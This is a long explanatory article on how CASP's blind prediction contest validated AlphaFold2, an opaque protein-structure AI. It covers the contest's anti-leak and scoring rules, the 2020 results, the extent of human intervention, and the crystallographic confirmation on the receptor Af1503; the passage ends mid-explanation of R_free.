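# AlphaFold and CASP: how blind prediction tests can validate a scientific AI whose workings are not understood

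## Protein structure prediction, AlphaFold and what "opaque" means here

AlphaFold is a series of artificial intelligence systems that compute the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. DeepMind, a London research company owned by Google, built them. Structural biologists have run CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), a blind test of methods for computing molecular structures, every two years since 1994. Entrants predict shapes that laboratories have not yet made public, and independent scientists score the predictions against the measured shapes. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021) report in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* that AlphaFold2, the second system in the series, was about as accurate as experiments on two thirds of the test cases in the 2020 round. Biologists soon began using its predictions, although nobody could explain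 in chemical terms how the system reached them.

### Proteins and how laboratories measure them

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in twenty standard kinds. Biologists call each link a residue. All residues share the same backbone atoms but differ in their side chains, some of which carry an electric charge while others repel water. As the chain folds, short stretches coil into helices or line up side by side as strands, and residues far apart along the chain can end up in contact. A protein's function depends on its folded shape. An enzyme speeds up a reaction because its fold holds a few particular residues around the molecule they act on. Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein's surface, so a chemist who knows the protein's shape has a much better idea of which molecules might fit.

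Laboratories have three main ways of measuring a protein's shape. In X-ray crystallography, researchers grow a crystal of the protein, send X-rays through it and work out the positions of the atoms from the pattern of scattered rays. Many proteins crystallise badly or not at all. In cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM), which needs no crystal, researchers freeze a thin film of protein solution, photograph many thousands of copies of the molecule and combine the images into a three-dimensional map. In nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectroscopy, they use a strong magnet and radio pulses to find out which atoms lie near one another, and software then searches for shapes that fit. Crystallography is still the most widely used method. Kryshtafovych and colleagues count 42 structures from X-rays, seven from cryo-EM and three from NMR among the 52 that laboratories supplied for the 2020 round of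 CASP. With all three methods, the published structure is a model fitted to data, and it contains errors.

Determining one protein structure by experiment takes months to years, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), the paper in which DeepMind described AlphaFold2. The same paper puts the number of distinct proteins with a known structure at around 100,000, compared with billions of known sequences. The Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive where researchers deposit finished structures, held about 175,000 entries in 2021, many of them repeat measurements. After decades of effort, experiments had covered 17% of the residues in human proteins, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021).

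### From sequence to coordinates

Protein sequences are easy to obtain because anyone can read them off a genome. In 1961 the biochemist Christian Anfinsen showed that an unfolded protein can refold by itself, which means that its sequence encodes its structure, though there are important exceptions. A computer program should therefore be able to compute the coordinates of every atom from the sequence.

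Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi (2021), in *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, warn against treating structure prediction as the whole of the protein folding problem. Scientists also want to know which physical forces drive folding and how a chain finds its shape so fast. A chain of 100 residues that tried conformations at random would need about 10^52 years, yet most small proteins fold in milliseconds to seconds. A program can predict final shapes well without explaining either the forces or the speed. Bouatta and colleagues compare such a program to a powerful new experimental technique, which provides structures but does not advance the theory of folding.

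Two lines of work preceded AlphaFold2. One simulated the physics atom by atom, and as of 2021 it could fold only small proteins of 10 to 80 residues from scratch. The other inferred structure from evolution. Related species have related versions of the same protein, and these versions mostly keep the same fold even as their sequences diverge. If changes at one position tend to accompany changes at another, the two residues probably touch, because when a mutation in one disrupts their contact, a second mutation in the other can often restore it. Enough such pairs give a rough map of which parts of the chain are close together.

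### AlphaFold2 in outline

AlphaFold2 relies mainly on the evolutionary evidence. Before the neural network runs, ordinary search software searches sequence databases, one of which covers over two billion sequences, for relatives of the target protein. It arranges them in a multiple sequence alignment, a table with one row per sequence and one column per residue. If the PDB contains structures of related proteins, the software adds a few as templates.

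The main part of the network, which DeepMind named the Evoformer, then works on two tables. One starts as the alignment. The other has an entry for every pair of residues in the target and comes to hold information about how the two lie relative to each other. The tables pass through 48 successive blocks of computation, and each block uses either table to update the other. Most of the updating happens by attention, a method from machine translation that lets every position draw on every other, however far away. For each position i in a sequence the network computes three lists of numbers, a query q, a key k and a value v. The score

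score(i, j) = (q_i · k_j) / √d + b_ij

sets how much position i takes from position j. Here d is the length of the query and key lists, and b_ij is a correction that the network reads from the pair table. The network converts the scores for each i into weights that add up to one, and the weighted sum of the values updates position i. Other steps impose some geometry. Three points in space have to satisfy the triangle inequality, for example, so the entry for residues i and j takes account of the entries for i and k and for j and k.

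A second part, the structure module, turns the tables into coordinates. It treats the residues as separate rigid pieces, all starting from one point, and moves and rotates each into place. Jumper and colleagues call this a "residue gas". The pieces can move apart in ways that would break a real chain, and a conventional physics program corrects the bonds at the end, without making the prediction more accurate. The whole network runs several times, with its output fed back in as input. The system also outputs a confidence score for each residue, which is its estimate of how accurate the prediction is there. One run of the released version takes about a minute on a graphics processor for a protein of 384 residues.

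The network's weights, the numbers that determine the queries, keys, values and corrections, all come from training. DeepMind trained the network on PDB structures released up to 30 April 2018 by repeatedly having it predict a structure, measuring the error and adjusting the weights to reduce it. Because the supply of PDB structures was limited, the team also used an early version of the network to predict structures for about 350,000 sequences, then trained the final network on a mixture of PDB structures and the more confident predictions. A single training run took about a week, and fine-tuning took about four more days.

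### In what sense the system is opaque

A system is opaque if people cannot explain its outputs in terms of the relevant science, even when they have its code and weights. AlphaFold2 is opaque in this sense, and for some months after the 2020 contest its method was also partly secret. When Lupas, Pereira and colleagues published *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* in May 2021, they could describe the method only as far as DeepMind had revealed it, although they had served on the team that assessed the 2020 predictions. The secrecy ended that July, less than a year after the contest, when Jumper and colleagues published the full architecture with pseudocode and DeepMind released the code and trained weights. Outsiders have since rebuilt the system from scratch as OpenFold.

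AlphaFold remained opaque. Anyone can now run the attention formula on a protein and find, say, that position 12 draws heavily on position 87 in the thirtieth block. But no one can translate the millions of such numbers into an argument a chemist would recognise, for example that two charges attract and an oily side chain has to be buried, so the chain turns at a certain point. Bouatta and colleagues point out that even the roles of query, key and value are only the designers' intentions, which the trained network may not follow. Jumper and colleagues note that the network places hydrogen bonds well although it has no scoring term for them.

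AlphaFold was largely opaque to its developers too. *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes their work on LmrP, a transporter protein that can open towards the inside or the outside of the cell. All five of their first predictions showed the same state. They supplied templates of only the other state, but the output hardly changed. They guessed that the very large alignment, with 5,702 sequences, was overriding the templates, so they removed it, and the network followed the templates. When they put 30 sequences back, the network predicted the second state. They had studied the network as one might study an organism, by changing the conditions and observing the result, and they did not need to know why it had first predicted only one state.

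Researchers have made AlphaFold somewhat less opaque. Jumper and colleagues attached a separate structure module to each of the 48 blocks so that they could watch the predicted shape develop. The prediction for the protein LmrP was right within the first few layers, while the one for ORF8, a small coronavirus protein, went through several rearrangements and needed nearly the full depth. Biologists can use this method to see when the network arrives at a shape, but not why.

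Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Two Stages of Folding*, studied OpenFold and two other folding networks by copying internal numbers from the computation for one protein into the computation for another. They tried to make a helical stretch come out as a hairpin (two strands joined by a tight turn), or the reverse. In ESMFold, one of the three networks, copying at every block worked in about 40% of roughly 10,000 trials. The early blocks carried chemical information such as charge, and the later ones carried something close to a map of distances. When the researchers pushed the internal numbers towards opposite charges on the two sides of a turn, hairpins formed, as a chemist would expect. This is the best available insight into how OpenFold, a close copy of AlphaFold2, works. However, the study concerns stretches of 12 to 25 residues, while one target in the 2020 contest had 2,180,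 and Lu and colleagues leave open whether larger structures arise in the same way.

The computation matches known chemistry imperfectly when the two are compared in more detail. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Structure, Not Sequence*, broke ESMFold's internal states into thousands of features, had a language model label them, and traced which features influence which. Known biochemistry supported about 73% of the links. One rejected link ran from a feature labelled as glycine and histidine to a feature labelled as disulfide bonds, which only cysteine can form. A label may be wrong, or the network may use an association without chemical meaning. It is hard to tell which, so a partial explanation like this also needs checking.

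Researchers also disagree about how AlphaFold works in broad terms. Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, present evidence that it has learned an approximate energy function, a measure of how physically favourable a shape is, and needs the evolutionary data in the alignments only to find the right region to search. Feldman and Skolnick (2026), in *AlphaInterp*, studied the successor system AlphaFold 3 and liken it to an advanced form of fold recognition, in which a program matches a sequence to known kinds of fold. When they removed the alignments for 400 proteins, average agreement with the measured structures fell from 0.94 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1. A system with a good energy function but no way to search would also fail, so this result does not resolve the disagreement. The answer matters in practice because a network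 that had learned some physics ought to be better at predicting proteins unlike any it was trained on.

### Outcome checks and process checks

There are two ways to judge work of this kind. An outcome check compares a system's outputs with what turns out to be true. For example, someone who knows nothing about clockwork can test a repaired watch by setting it to the station clock and comparing the two a week later. A process check examines how the system produced its outputs. A teacher does this when reading a pupil's long division line by line, and would notice if two mistakes had cancelled out to give the right answer.

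Biologists are used to being able to check how a result was reached. *Microbial diversity as a foundation for biological AI* (2026) gives the example of BLAST, the standard program for finding relatives of a protein. BLAST bases its score on an alignment of two sequences, which the user can inspect and, if it looks wrong, reject. Similarly, crystallographers can check whether a colleague's measured structure fits the diffraction data, even if the structure doesn't explain why the protein folds as it does. Bouatta and colleagues recall that the physicist Richard Feynman complained in the 1960s, of the first measured proteins, that "we do not understand why it works the way it does". But people still had grounds to accept those structures, because they could inspect how the coordinates were derived from the crystal.

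AlphaFold2 offers no such route in any detail, and may never. Bouatta and colleagues describe a pessimistic view, in which each fold results from so many simultaneous interactions that no short explanation exists, and a more hopeful one, in which better tools will translate what the networks have learned into human concepts. Lupas and colleagues wonder whether predicting structures was simply too hard for the human mind, and they regard the objection that a solution requires understanding as semantic.

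If they are right, biologists accepted work that they could not have done themselves and cannot follow. People can judge such work by its results without understanding the concepts that produced it. To do so, they need a true answer, obtained independently, to compare with the results, and assurance that neither the system nor the people running it already had that answer.

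## The blind contest: CASP's rules and the 2020 result

In the early 1990s, several research groups reported rapid progress in computing protein structures from sequences. Some had simplified the physics of the protein chain. Others used threading, in which a program lays a new sequence onto known structures to find the best match. When biologists applied these methods to real problems, they performed worse than reported. Lupas and colleagues suggest that some of the published successes were "postdictions", meaning that the predictors already knew the structure they claimed to predict.

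This can happen without dishonesty. Suppose a researcher tries ten versions of a program on a protein of known structure and publishes the version that comes closest. The program never reads the structure, but the researcher has used the structure to choose the version, and that version may do no better than the other nine on the next protein.

In 1994 a group led by John Moult of the University of Maryland started CASP to rule this out. A laboratory knows a protein's sequence well before it publishes the structure, and the organisers use that interval to collect blind predictions. A prediction is blind if it is fixed before the predictor, or anyone helping the predictor, can see the answer.

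### How a round works

A round begins with a request to laboratories. For 2020, CASP asked crystallographers, NMR spectroscopists and electron microscopists for details of structures they expected to make public before mid-September. A protein that the organisers accept becomes a target. The laboratory eventually supplies its structure, and the assessors score the predictions against this reference structure. In 2020, 39 laboratory teams from 15 countries took part.

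The laboratories have to keep their structures secret while prediction is open. In its *Target Submission Instructions* for the 2026 round, CASP asks them to hold the structure back for at least four weeks and to publish no preprint, online picture or conference abstract that would give it away. A laboratory can also mark its entry in the Protein Data Bank as a CASP target, and the archive then withholds the structure, currently for eight weeks. The organisers drop targets when information gets out. *Target highlights in CASP13*, an account of the 2018 round by the scientists who supplied its structures, reports eight cancellations among 75 proteins and complexes, some because the structure was not ready and some because relevant information had appeared too early.

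The organisers do not need a structure before its public release, as they told laboratories in a call for the 2018 round on the website of RCSB PDB, the archive's American data centre. Laboratories have not yet solved some of the structures when the sequences go out. According to *Target highlights in CASP14*, the organisers cancelled eight entries in 2020 because the laboratories had not solved them in time. Nobody could have leaked a structure that was still unsolved during the prediction period.

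The organisers post each sequence on the CASP website and send it automatically to the registered servers, which are programs that must return a prediction without human help. In 2020 the first sequences went out on 18 May and the last on 31 July. Servers had 72 hours, while expert groups, which CASP also calls human groups, usually had three weeks and could intervene as they liked. (For the 2026 round, CASP's *Questions and Answers* gives them two weeks.) The short deadline leaves little time for a skilled biologist to correct a server's mistakes, so the server results test the program alone. Both deadlines also limit how long the laboratories have to keep their structures secret.

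Expert groups cannot see the experimental answer, but they may start from the servers' predictions, which in 2020 the organisers released in stages between two and six days after the server deadline. *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* points out that servers have access to neither the answer nor other entrants' predictions.

The organisers stop accepting predictions for a target at noon Pacific time on its closing date, so nobody can correct a prediction once the structure appears. A group may submit up to five models of each target and must number them, so that assessors can judge groups on their first choices alone. Without the cap, a group could submit hundreds of different models and later point to the one that happened to fit.

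Assessors then compare the predictions with the reference structures, with a separate team for each category. In 2020 Andrei Lupas of the Max Planck Institute in Tübingen led the team for high-accuracy models, and Nick Grishin of the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center led the one for the hardest targets. Assessors may not compete in the part of the contest they judge, and entrants may not contact them. Assessors also see only group numbers, so in 2020 they did not know that group 427 was AlphaFold2. *Updates to the CASP Infrastructure in 2024* (Kryshtafovych, Milostan and colleagues, 2025) describes the software that checks formats and deadlines, runs the standard measurements and gives assessors password-protected access to anonymised results. These rules guard against favouritism and the subtler problem of an assessor looking harder for merit in a famous group's work.

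Assessors can introduce new measures, which might make unchanged performance look like progress. The organisers therefore ask for results on the previous round's measures too, where possible. Shortly before the conference that closes each round, they publish every prediction with its scores, so a group cannot report only its successes and anyone can recalculate the results.

Information about the answers could still leak to a predictor. A crystallographer could pass coordinates to a friend, and CASP has no way to inspect private messages. One assessor raised the possibility of cheating when he saw group 427's predictions in August 2020. However, the rules make a large-scale leak difficult because dozens of unconnected laboratories hold the structures, and some have not finished solving them.

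### How the assessors measure agreement

CASP's main score is GDT_TS (global distance test, total score), which the organisers introduced in the third round. It uses only the alpha carbons, one backbone atom per residue. Because a predicted structure can lie in any position and orientation, software first shifts and rotates it to fit the reference structure. The software then finds the percentage of alpha carbons that lie within a set distance of their counterparts. It does this for distances of 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre), each time with the superposition that gives the highest percentage. The score is the average of the four:

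GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

P1 is the percentage of alpha carbons within 1 Å of their correct positions, P2 the percentage within 2 Å, and so on. Neighbouring alpha carbons in a chain are about 3.8 Å apart, so 1 Å is a strict requirement and 8 Å a loose one. Suppose a prediction has 70% of its alpha carbons within 1 Å, 85% within 2 Å, 95% within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å. Its score is (70 + 85 + 95 + 100) / 4 = 87.5.

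Chemists more often compare structures by root-mean-square deviation (RMSD), the square root of the average squared distance between matching atoms. Squaring gives large errors great weight. If a program places 90 of a protein's 100 residues exactly but puts a tail of ten residues 30 Å from its true position, the RMSD with the correct part aligned is the square root of 10 × 30² / 100, or about 9.5 Å. That looks like failure, yet the GDT_TS is 90. The organisers wanted a measure that gave credit for partly correct structures, because for most of CASP's history those were the best anyone produced.

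Lupas and colleagues give a rough guide to the scale. A largely random structure scores about 20. At 50 the chain follows the right overall path, at 70 the model is accurate both overall and locally, and above 80 the finer details are increasingly correct. GDT_TS does not measure the accuracy of side chains, which often determine whether a drug molecule fits. Bouatta and colleagues note that assessors also use several other measures, covering features as fine as hydrogen bonds.

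Kryshtafovych and colleagues treat about 90 as the highest score to expect, even from an excellent method. The reference structure contains experimental error, so even a perfect prediction would differ from it in places. Neighbouring molecules in a crystal can also press a flexible loop into a shape that it would not have in a cell, and entrants do not know how the molecules will pack. Daniel Rigden, an assessor in 2020, examined small regions in seven targets where the best predictions differed from experiment. Of the 105 residues in these regions, 64 were close to a contact between neighbouring molecules in the crystal.

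The figure of 90 came from past results. When Kryshtafovych and colleagues plotted the best scores of earlier rounds against target difficulty, the trend lines reached about 90 for the easiest targets, which had close relatives with known structures. They took this as the approximate limit. It is not a firm limit, because it may partly reflect the methods of the time, and the 2020 trend line started at about 95. In their guide, Lupas and colleagues equate only scores above 95 with structures built from experimental data, although they also describe a score of 92.4 as within the experimental range. Whether a prediction is "competitive with experiment" therefore depends somewhat on the threshold. At 90, the RMSD between predicted and measured alpha carbons is about 1.5 Å, roughly the length of a carbon-carbon bond.

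### Twenty-four years of slow progress

In the first round, only the known structure of a related protein was reliably useful, and even then entrants found it hard to produce a model that was closer to the target than the relative itself. Predictions for proteins without such a relative were essentially random. The organisers wrote, "Plenty went wrong with these predictions", and considered these failures the main value of the exercise. After the second round, in 1996, the *New York Times* ran the headline "Proteins 1, Computer 0".

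Results improved over the next few rounds, mostly because better search software could find more distant relatives to copy from. Progress then largely stopped between the fifth round, in 2002, and the twelfth, in 2016. For example, from 2000 to 2014, about 20% of the most confident long-range contacts predicted from paired mutations in the best entries were correct. The figure rose to just under 50% in 2016, with better statistical methods, and to around 70% in 2018, with deep learning.

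This long record of failure makes the later success more convincing. Some of the best researchers in the field entered CASP round after round and got mediocre scores, and they had good reason to look for weaknesses in the test that they could exploit. If it had been possible to score highly without predicting structures accurately, somebody would probably have done it before 2020.

In 2018 the best scores for the hardest targets rose from around 40 to over 60. Several leading groups had begun using neural networks to predict the distances between residues. DeepMind, entering for the first time, came first with the original AlphaFold. Its network estimated a range of probable distances for each pair of residues, and a separate program then looked for a shape that fit them. DeepMind built on methods that other CASP entrants had pioneered. Its lead was larger than usual, but it produced the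 best model for only about a third of the targets.

CASP rounds are hard to compare because the proteins are different each time. *Evaluation of template-based modeling in CASP13* also notes that the targets had been getting larger, and that the way organisers divide proteins for scoring depends partly on how well the entrants do. The organisers adjust for difficulty with a scale based on each target's similarity to proteins of known structure, but the adjustment is crude, and a rise of three or four points between rounds might mean little. The 2018 rise was far larger, and the 2020 rise was larger still for the hardest proteins.

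### What happened in 2020

In the fourteenth round, CASP14, research groups from 19 countries took part. The 97 groups tested 215 methods and submitted more than 67,000 predictions in six categories. The organisers divided the 52 experimental structures into 96 evaluation units for scoring single chains. Many proteins consist of several domains, compact parts that fold more or less independently, and a program may predict each domain well but join them at the wrong angle. If assessors scored only the whole chain, the wrong angle would hide the program's success with the individual domains. The organisers therefore compared entrants' results on separate and combined domains, and used the comparison to decide how to split the proteins.

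Expert groups had to predict 92 of the 96 units, because the organisers had kept a few easier targets for servers. AlphaFold2's median score on these units was 92.4. According to Jumper and colleagues, the best of its five models scored above 90 for 58 units and above 70 for 87. Kryshtafovych and colleagues took the best model from any group for each of the 96 units and found that about two thirds scored above 90. AlphaFold2 supplied nearly all of these best models. Another group got a higher GDT_TS on only four targets.

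AlphaFold2's median score was below 95, so by that stricter standard fewer than half of its predictions would have matched experiment. But its lead over other methods does not depend on the threshold. On the hardest targets, AlphaFold2 usually scored above 80 and got most details right, while the next best models scored below 60 and got little more than the overall path right.

The results on the hardest proteins are particularly informative because these proteins had no detectable relative among the known structures for a program to copy. In earlier rounds, scores had fallen steeply from easy to hard targets, but in 2020 the trend line fell only from about 95 to about 85. Among the best models for the 23 units in the hardest class, about 30% scored above 90 and 75% scored 80 or more. The organisers could not tell whether the remaining difference came from the predictions or from the reference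 structures. Harder targets tended to have poorer experimental data, and in a few cases the reference structure itself was in doubt.

To rank the groups, the organisers convert each GDT_TS into a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations by which a prediction exceeds the average for that unit:

z = (score − average score) / standard deviation

If the average for a unit is 60 and the standard deviation is 12, a score of 90 gives z = 2.5. The organisers remove predictions with z below −2 and recalculate, so that a few very poor entries do not raise everyone else's scores. They then add up each group's z-scores. AlphaFold2's total was 244.0, and the next highest was 90.8, from David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington. The averages per unit were 2.65 and 0.99.

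CASP's ranking table, *TS Analysis*, also shows how consistent AlphaFold2 was. The organisers sum the z-scores in two ways, first counting any score below −2 as −2, then counting all negative scores as zero. Baker's group gets 90.8 by the first method and 92.1 by the second, because it did worse than average on some units. AlphaFold2 gets 244.0 either way, so it must have scored at least as well as the average entrant on all 92 units.

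The first method also discourages groups from predicting only the proteins that suit them. An entry called FOLDYNE predicted a single unit and did well on it, with a z-score of 0.73, but it lost two points for each of the 91 units it skipped, for a total of −181.3. Selective reporting is a common way to make a method look better than it is, but here it would have put a group near the bottom of the 146 entries.

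The 96 units are not 96 independent tests. Nine of the targets were pieces of a single protein, a very large RNA polymerase (an enzyme that copies genes into RNA), and whatever helped or hurt a program on one piece probably affected its results on the others. These nine did not raise AlphaFold2's average, which was 85.4 on them and 88.0 on all units. Bouatta and colleagues also note that CASP's targets are on the whole harder to predict than a newly measured protein picked at random, so the choice of targets did not make the test easier.

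Scoring by domain conceals errors in how the domains are positioned relative to each other. For the transporter LmrP, AlphaFold2 predicted the individual domains well from the start, but the best of its first five predictions for the whole chain scored only 60.8 because the domains were at the wrong angle to each other. The best of the models DeepMind eventually submitted scored 79.3. A biologist who wanted to know how LmrP moves a molecule across the membrane would have cared mostly about that angle.

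Other groups had improved too. Public servers in 2020 did about as well as the best groups, including DeepMind, had done in 2018. *Improving protein tertiary structure prediction by deep learning and distance prediction* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes MULTICOM, which ranked seventh and also used deep learning to predict distances between residues. Neural networks were common among the entrants by then, so their use alone cannot explain AlphaFold2's lead.

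### How much did people help?

DeepMind entered AlphaFold2 as an expert group and submitted nothing as a server, so strictly speaking the contest tested a team of researchers using a program, not the program alone. If the team's knowledge of biology had supplied much of the accuracy, biologists could have learned little from CASP14 about how accurate AlphaFold2 would be when they ran it themselves.

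Jumper and colleagues report that one researcher at a time ran the system, on a weekly rota, and inspected each prediction with a standard set of plots and checks. They looked for suspiciously similar results among the five models, overlapping atoms, and low confidence scores. The team submitted almost all predictions unchanged. They intervened on about ten targets, and the intervention made a substantial difference for three of these, including LmrP.

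The RNA polymerase needed the most work. The organisers had released it both as a chain of 2,180 residues and in pieces. When AlphaFold2 predicted the last piece from that piece's own sequence, it found few related sequences, and the result scored 16.6, no better than a random structure. A search with the full sequence found many more relatives. But the network had been trained on stretches of 256 residues, and the full chain was more than eight times as long, so parts of the predicted structure collapsed or stayed unfolded. The researchers therefore searched with the whole sequence, cut the resulting alignment into pieces, and predicted the pieces separately. They then gave some of the predicted pieces back to the network as templates for the full chain, which raised the last piece's score to 83.3.

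For ORF8, the coronavirus protein, the first search found only 19 sequences. The researchers found five more in another database. They also built an experimental version of AlphaFold2 with four linked copies of the network, which could propose different shapes, and ranked the results by the system's confidence. In this case, they also judged the output partly by knowledge from outside the system. Published evidence indicated that ORF8 has nine strands, and they were somewhat reassured that the predictions with more strands ranked higher.

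The interventions raised the GDT_TS of the first-choice models by an average of 1.14 points over all units, which is small compared with AlphaFold2's lead of more than 20 points on the hardest proteins. The team also used what it learned to change the program. For example, it retrained the network on stretches of 384 residues, which largely fixed the problem with long chains, and used the improved version for the later targets. When the researchers ran the final version on every target without intervening, its models scored on average only 0.01 points lower than the submitted ones.

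This second comparison is weaker evidence than the contest itself. DeepMind did the calculation, after changing the program in response to difficulties with the same proteins. The team had not seen the reference structures, so the changes did not depend on them, but a program adjusted to handle one giant polymerase may do unusually well on that polymerase. DeepMind would have done better to enter AlphaFold2 in both categories, as several other groups did with their systems, so that the assessors could measure the difference. Still, AlphaFold2 produced its predictions within a day and usually much faster, so it could have met the 72-hour deadline for most targets.

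Expert groups may use the servers' predictions, so DeepMind could have borrowed from them. Jumper and colleagues describe no such borrowing, and it could not have explained the result anyway, because no server's predictions were nearly as accurate as DeepMind's.

The category mattered less by 2020 than it once had. *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction* (Moult, Fidelis and colleagues, 2007) reported that automatic servers were already approaching the accuracy of expert teams.

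### The dispute over the unpublished method

CASP requires all entrants to submit a short description of their methods, and expects speakers at its conference to explain them about as fully as in a published paper. DeepMind did not meet that standard at the December 2020 conference, and the wait for its full description and code caused considerable argument. Most previous entrants had been academic groups, who depend on one another's published methods, and DeepMind had drawn on those methods in 2018.

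Kryshtafovych and colleagues replied that a company works under different constraints and that CASP has no practical way to make entrants release code and data. They also argued from precedent that the delay might not matter much. DeepMind had published the details of its first system many months after the 2018 conference, without the code, but other groups had substantially overtaken that system by 2020. In 2021 Baker's group reported accuracy similar to AlphaFold2's before the field had much time to study DeepMind's full account.

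The precedent addresses the complaint that secrecy would hold back progress, but not the complaint that outsiders could not check DeepMind's claims. This mattered little for the CASP targets, because the predictions and reference structures were both available and the comparison between them did not depend on what DeepMind disclosed. The assessors had scored group 427 without knowing its name or method. But until July 2021, other scientists had to rely on DeepMind's account of how AlphaFold2 performed on anything beyond those targets, because they could not run it on proteins of their own choosing, change the input to see what happened, or find out how it performed without DeepMind's staff.

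The organisers could have avoided this by requiring entrants to release their code, but they chose not to. Such a rule might have kept DeepMind out, and CASP would then have had no measurement of the most accurate system.

### What the organisers declared solved

Kryshtafovych and colleagues concluded that the problem of computing accurate structures from sequences was solved, "at least for single, ordered, proteins". Lupas and colleagues agreed that it was solved for most proteins, provided the program had access to the databases of sequences and structures.

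"Single" means one chain by itself. Most proteins work in combination with other molecules, and CASP14 had a separate category for complexes, with 39 groups and 22 targets, where there had been little progress since 2018. Even in the main category, one of AlphaFold2's worst results was for a protein whose shape depends on its neighbours. The protein is a subunit of a bacterial flagellum, the filament that bacteria use to swim, and part of each copy fits into the next. AlphaFold2's best model scored 50.5. The organisers did not regard this as a failure of computation, because entrants had not received specific information about how the copies fit together, but the model was still a poor guide to the protein as it exists in the bacterium.

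"Ordered" means the protein settles into a definite shape. Many proteins have stretches that do not, and CASP provides little evidence about these. If a region is too flexible to show up in the measured structure, the assessors have nothing to compare the prediction with, so they leave it out of the score. In general, the contest could only test predictions for proteins whose structures some laboratory had been able to measure.

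Some scientists objected to the word "solved" even with these qualifications, because AlphaFold2 uses the sequences of related proteins, while a real protein folds without that information. The organisers replied that the best predictions for the hardest targets had got worse with fewer related sequences in 2016 and 2018, but not in 2020. DeepMind tested a much larger set of proteins and still found some loss of accuracy with fewer than about 30 sequences, although some predictions from a single sequence were accurate.

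Another objection was that a solution should also explain how a chain folds, because a chain could never find its shape without a specific path to follow. The organisers thought this argument was mistaken. The drop in energy as a chain folds is enough to guide it, and biochemists have designed many proteins that fold properly without designing a path for them.

The organisers had less to say to people who were uneasy because nobody knew what the network was doing. They acknowledged that key parts of the physics remained unexplained, and expected the same difficulty to arise as AI solved other scientific problems. They were confident that AlphaFold2 did more than recognise patterns it had seen, since a protein's atoms can be arranged in vastly more ways than the Protein Data Bank contains. But they doubted that it had learned the forces between atoms in a physicist's sense. Two of the hardest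 targets bind zinc, and another holds two haem groups, which are iron-containing molecules. AlphaFold2 accurately placed the residues around the zinc and haem, although neither was part of the calculation.

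## Laboratory confirmation outside the contest's scoring

AlphaFold2's results in 2020 were so good that some scientists suspected fraud. Cedric Govaerts of the Université Libre de Bruxelles had worked for about ten years on the structure of a membrane transporter before he gave its sequence to CASP. Less than a month later the organisers sent him the best prediction, in two halves, which differed from the measured halves by 0.7 and 0.6 Å. In December 2020 he told other crystallographers, in a mailing-list thread called *AlphaFold*, that his group had suspected fraud because it had exchanged its coordinates with colleagues over the internet several times. Mark van Raaij, who had supplied another target, admitted wondering, mostly as a joke, whether DeepMind could read the unpublished structures that researchers send each other by Gmail, which belongs to the same company.

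The organisers told Govaerts that he had no reason to suspect wrongdoing, because group 427 had predicted other targets equally well. That argument is weak, because anyone who could read crystallographers' email would also have done well on many targets. Better evidence came from a protein whose structure no laboratory had managed to solve.

### The receptor Af1503

Af1503 is a receptor from the archaeal microbe *Archaeoglobus fulgidus*. It sits in the cell membrane and passes signals from one side to the other. Andrei Lupas's department in Tübingen had studied it for years to find out how such signals cross. According to Lupas's slides on the case, *Archaeal Transmembrane Receptor Af1503*, the department had X-ray data for the full receptor by 2010, at a resolution of 3.5 Å (the size of the finest detail in the data, so smaller is better). It could not convert the data into a structure by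 any method it tried.

During the 2020 round, the organisers and assessors met online to discuss the predictions of group 427 (AlphaFold2). Nick Grishin, one of the assessors, said that the group was either close to solving the folding problem "or they cheated somehow". Lupas and colleagues say they then mentioned their unsolved X-ray data on a receptor and asked whether group 427 could produce a model good enough to solve the structure. The receptor became target T1100, and Lupas said that the group "could not possibly have cheated on this". Service (2020), in *‘The game has changed.’ AI triumphs at protein folding*, reports that Lupas's team fitted AlphaFold2's model to the X-ray data within half an hour of receiving it.

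He was so sure because of what had kept his team from solving the structure and how a predicted model could help.

### The phase problem and molecular replacement

A crystal contains the same arrangement of molecules repeated in every direction. When X-rays pass through it, they scatter into many separate beams, and each beam makes a spot on the detector. From these spots a crystallographer wants to calculate the electron density, which is high where there are atoms:

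ρ(x) = (1/V) Σ |F(h)| cos(2π h·x − φ(h))

Here ρ(x) is the density at point x, V is the volume of the crystal's repeating unit, and the sum runs over all the spots h. The density is a sum of waves, one for each spot. The amplitude |F(h)| is the height of the wave, and the phase φ(h) determines where its crests lie. The brightness of a spot gives the amplitude, but the detector does not record the phase, so crystallographers cannot add the waves up. They call this the phase problem.

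Crystallographers can recover the missing phases by doing more experiments, for example with crystals that contain heavy metal atoms, but they usually use molecular replacement, which takes the phases from a model. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* (McCoy, Sammito and Read, 2022) estimates that around 80% of protein crystal structures are now solved this way, up from around 50% in 2000.

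The crystallographer starts with a structure that should resemble the unknown protein's, traditionally that of a related protein from the Protein Data Bank. Software rotates this model and moves it around the crystal's repeating unit. For each position, it calculates how bright the spots would be if the crystal contained the model there and compares the result with the measured brightness. If one position fits much better than the others, the software calculates phases from the model in that position and combines them with the measured amplitudes to make a first density map. The crystallographer corrects the model wherever it disagrees with the map, calculates better phases from the corrected model, and repeats these steps until the map stops improving.

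A common measure of the fit is the log-likelihood gain (LLG):

LLG = log P(data | model in this position) − log P(data | same atoms at random)

P is the probability of obtaining the measured data under each assumption. An LLG above a threshold of 30 to 60, depending on the crystal's symmetry, means the position is probably correct. If the model has the wrong shape, usually no position reaches the threshold.

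A poor model may still pass this stage, so crystallographers also use a check that resembles a small blind test. They set aside a few per cent of the spots at the start and never use them when they correct the model. At the end they calculate how badly the model predicts these spots:

R_free = Σ | |F_obs| − |F_calc| | / Σ |F_obs|

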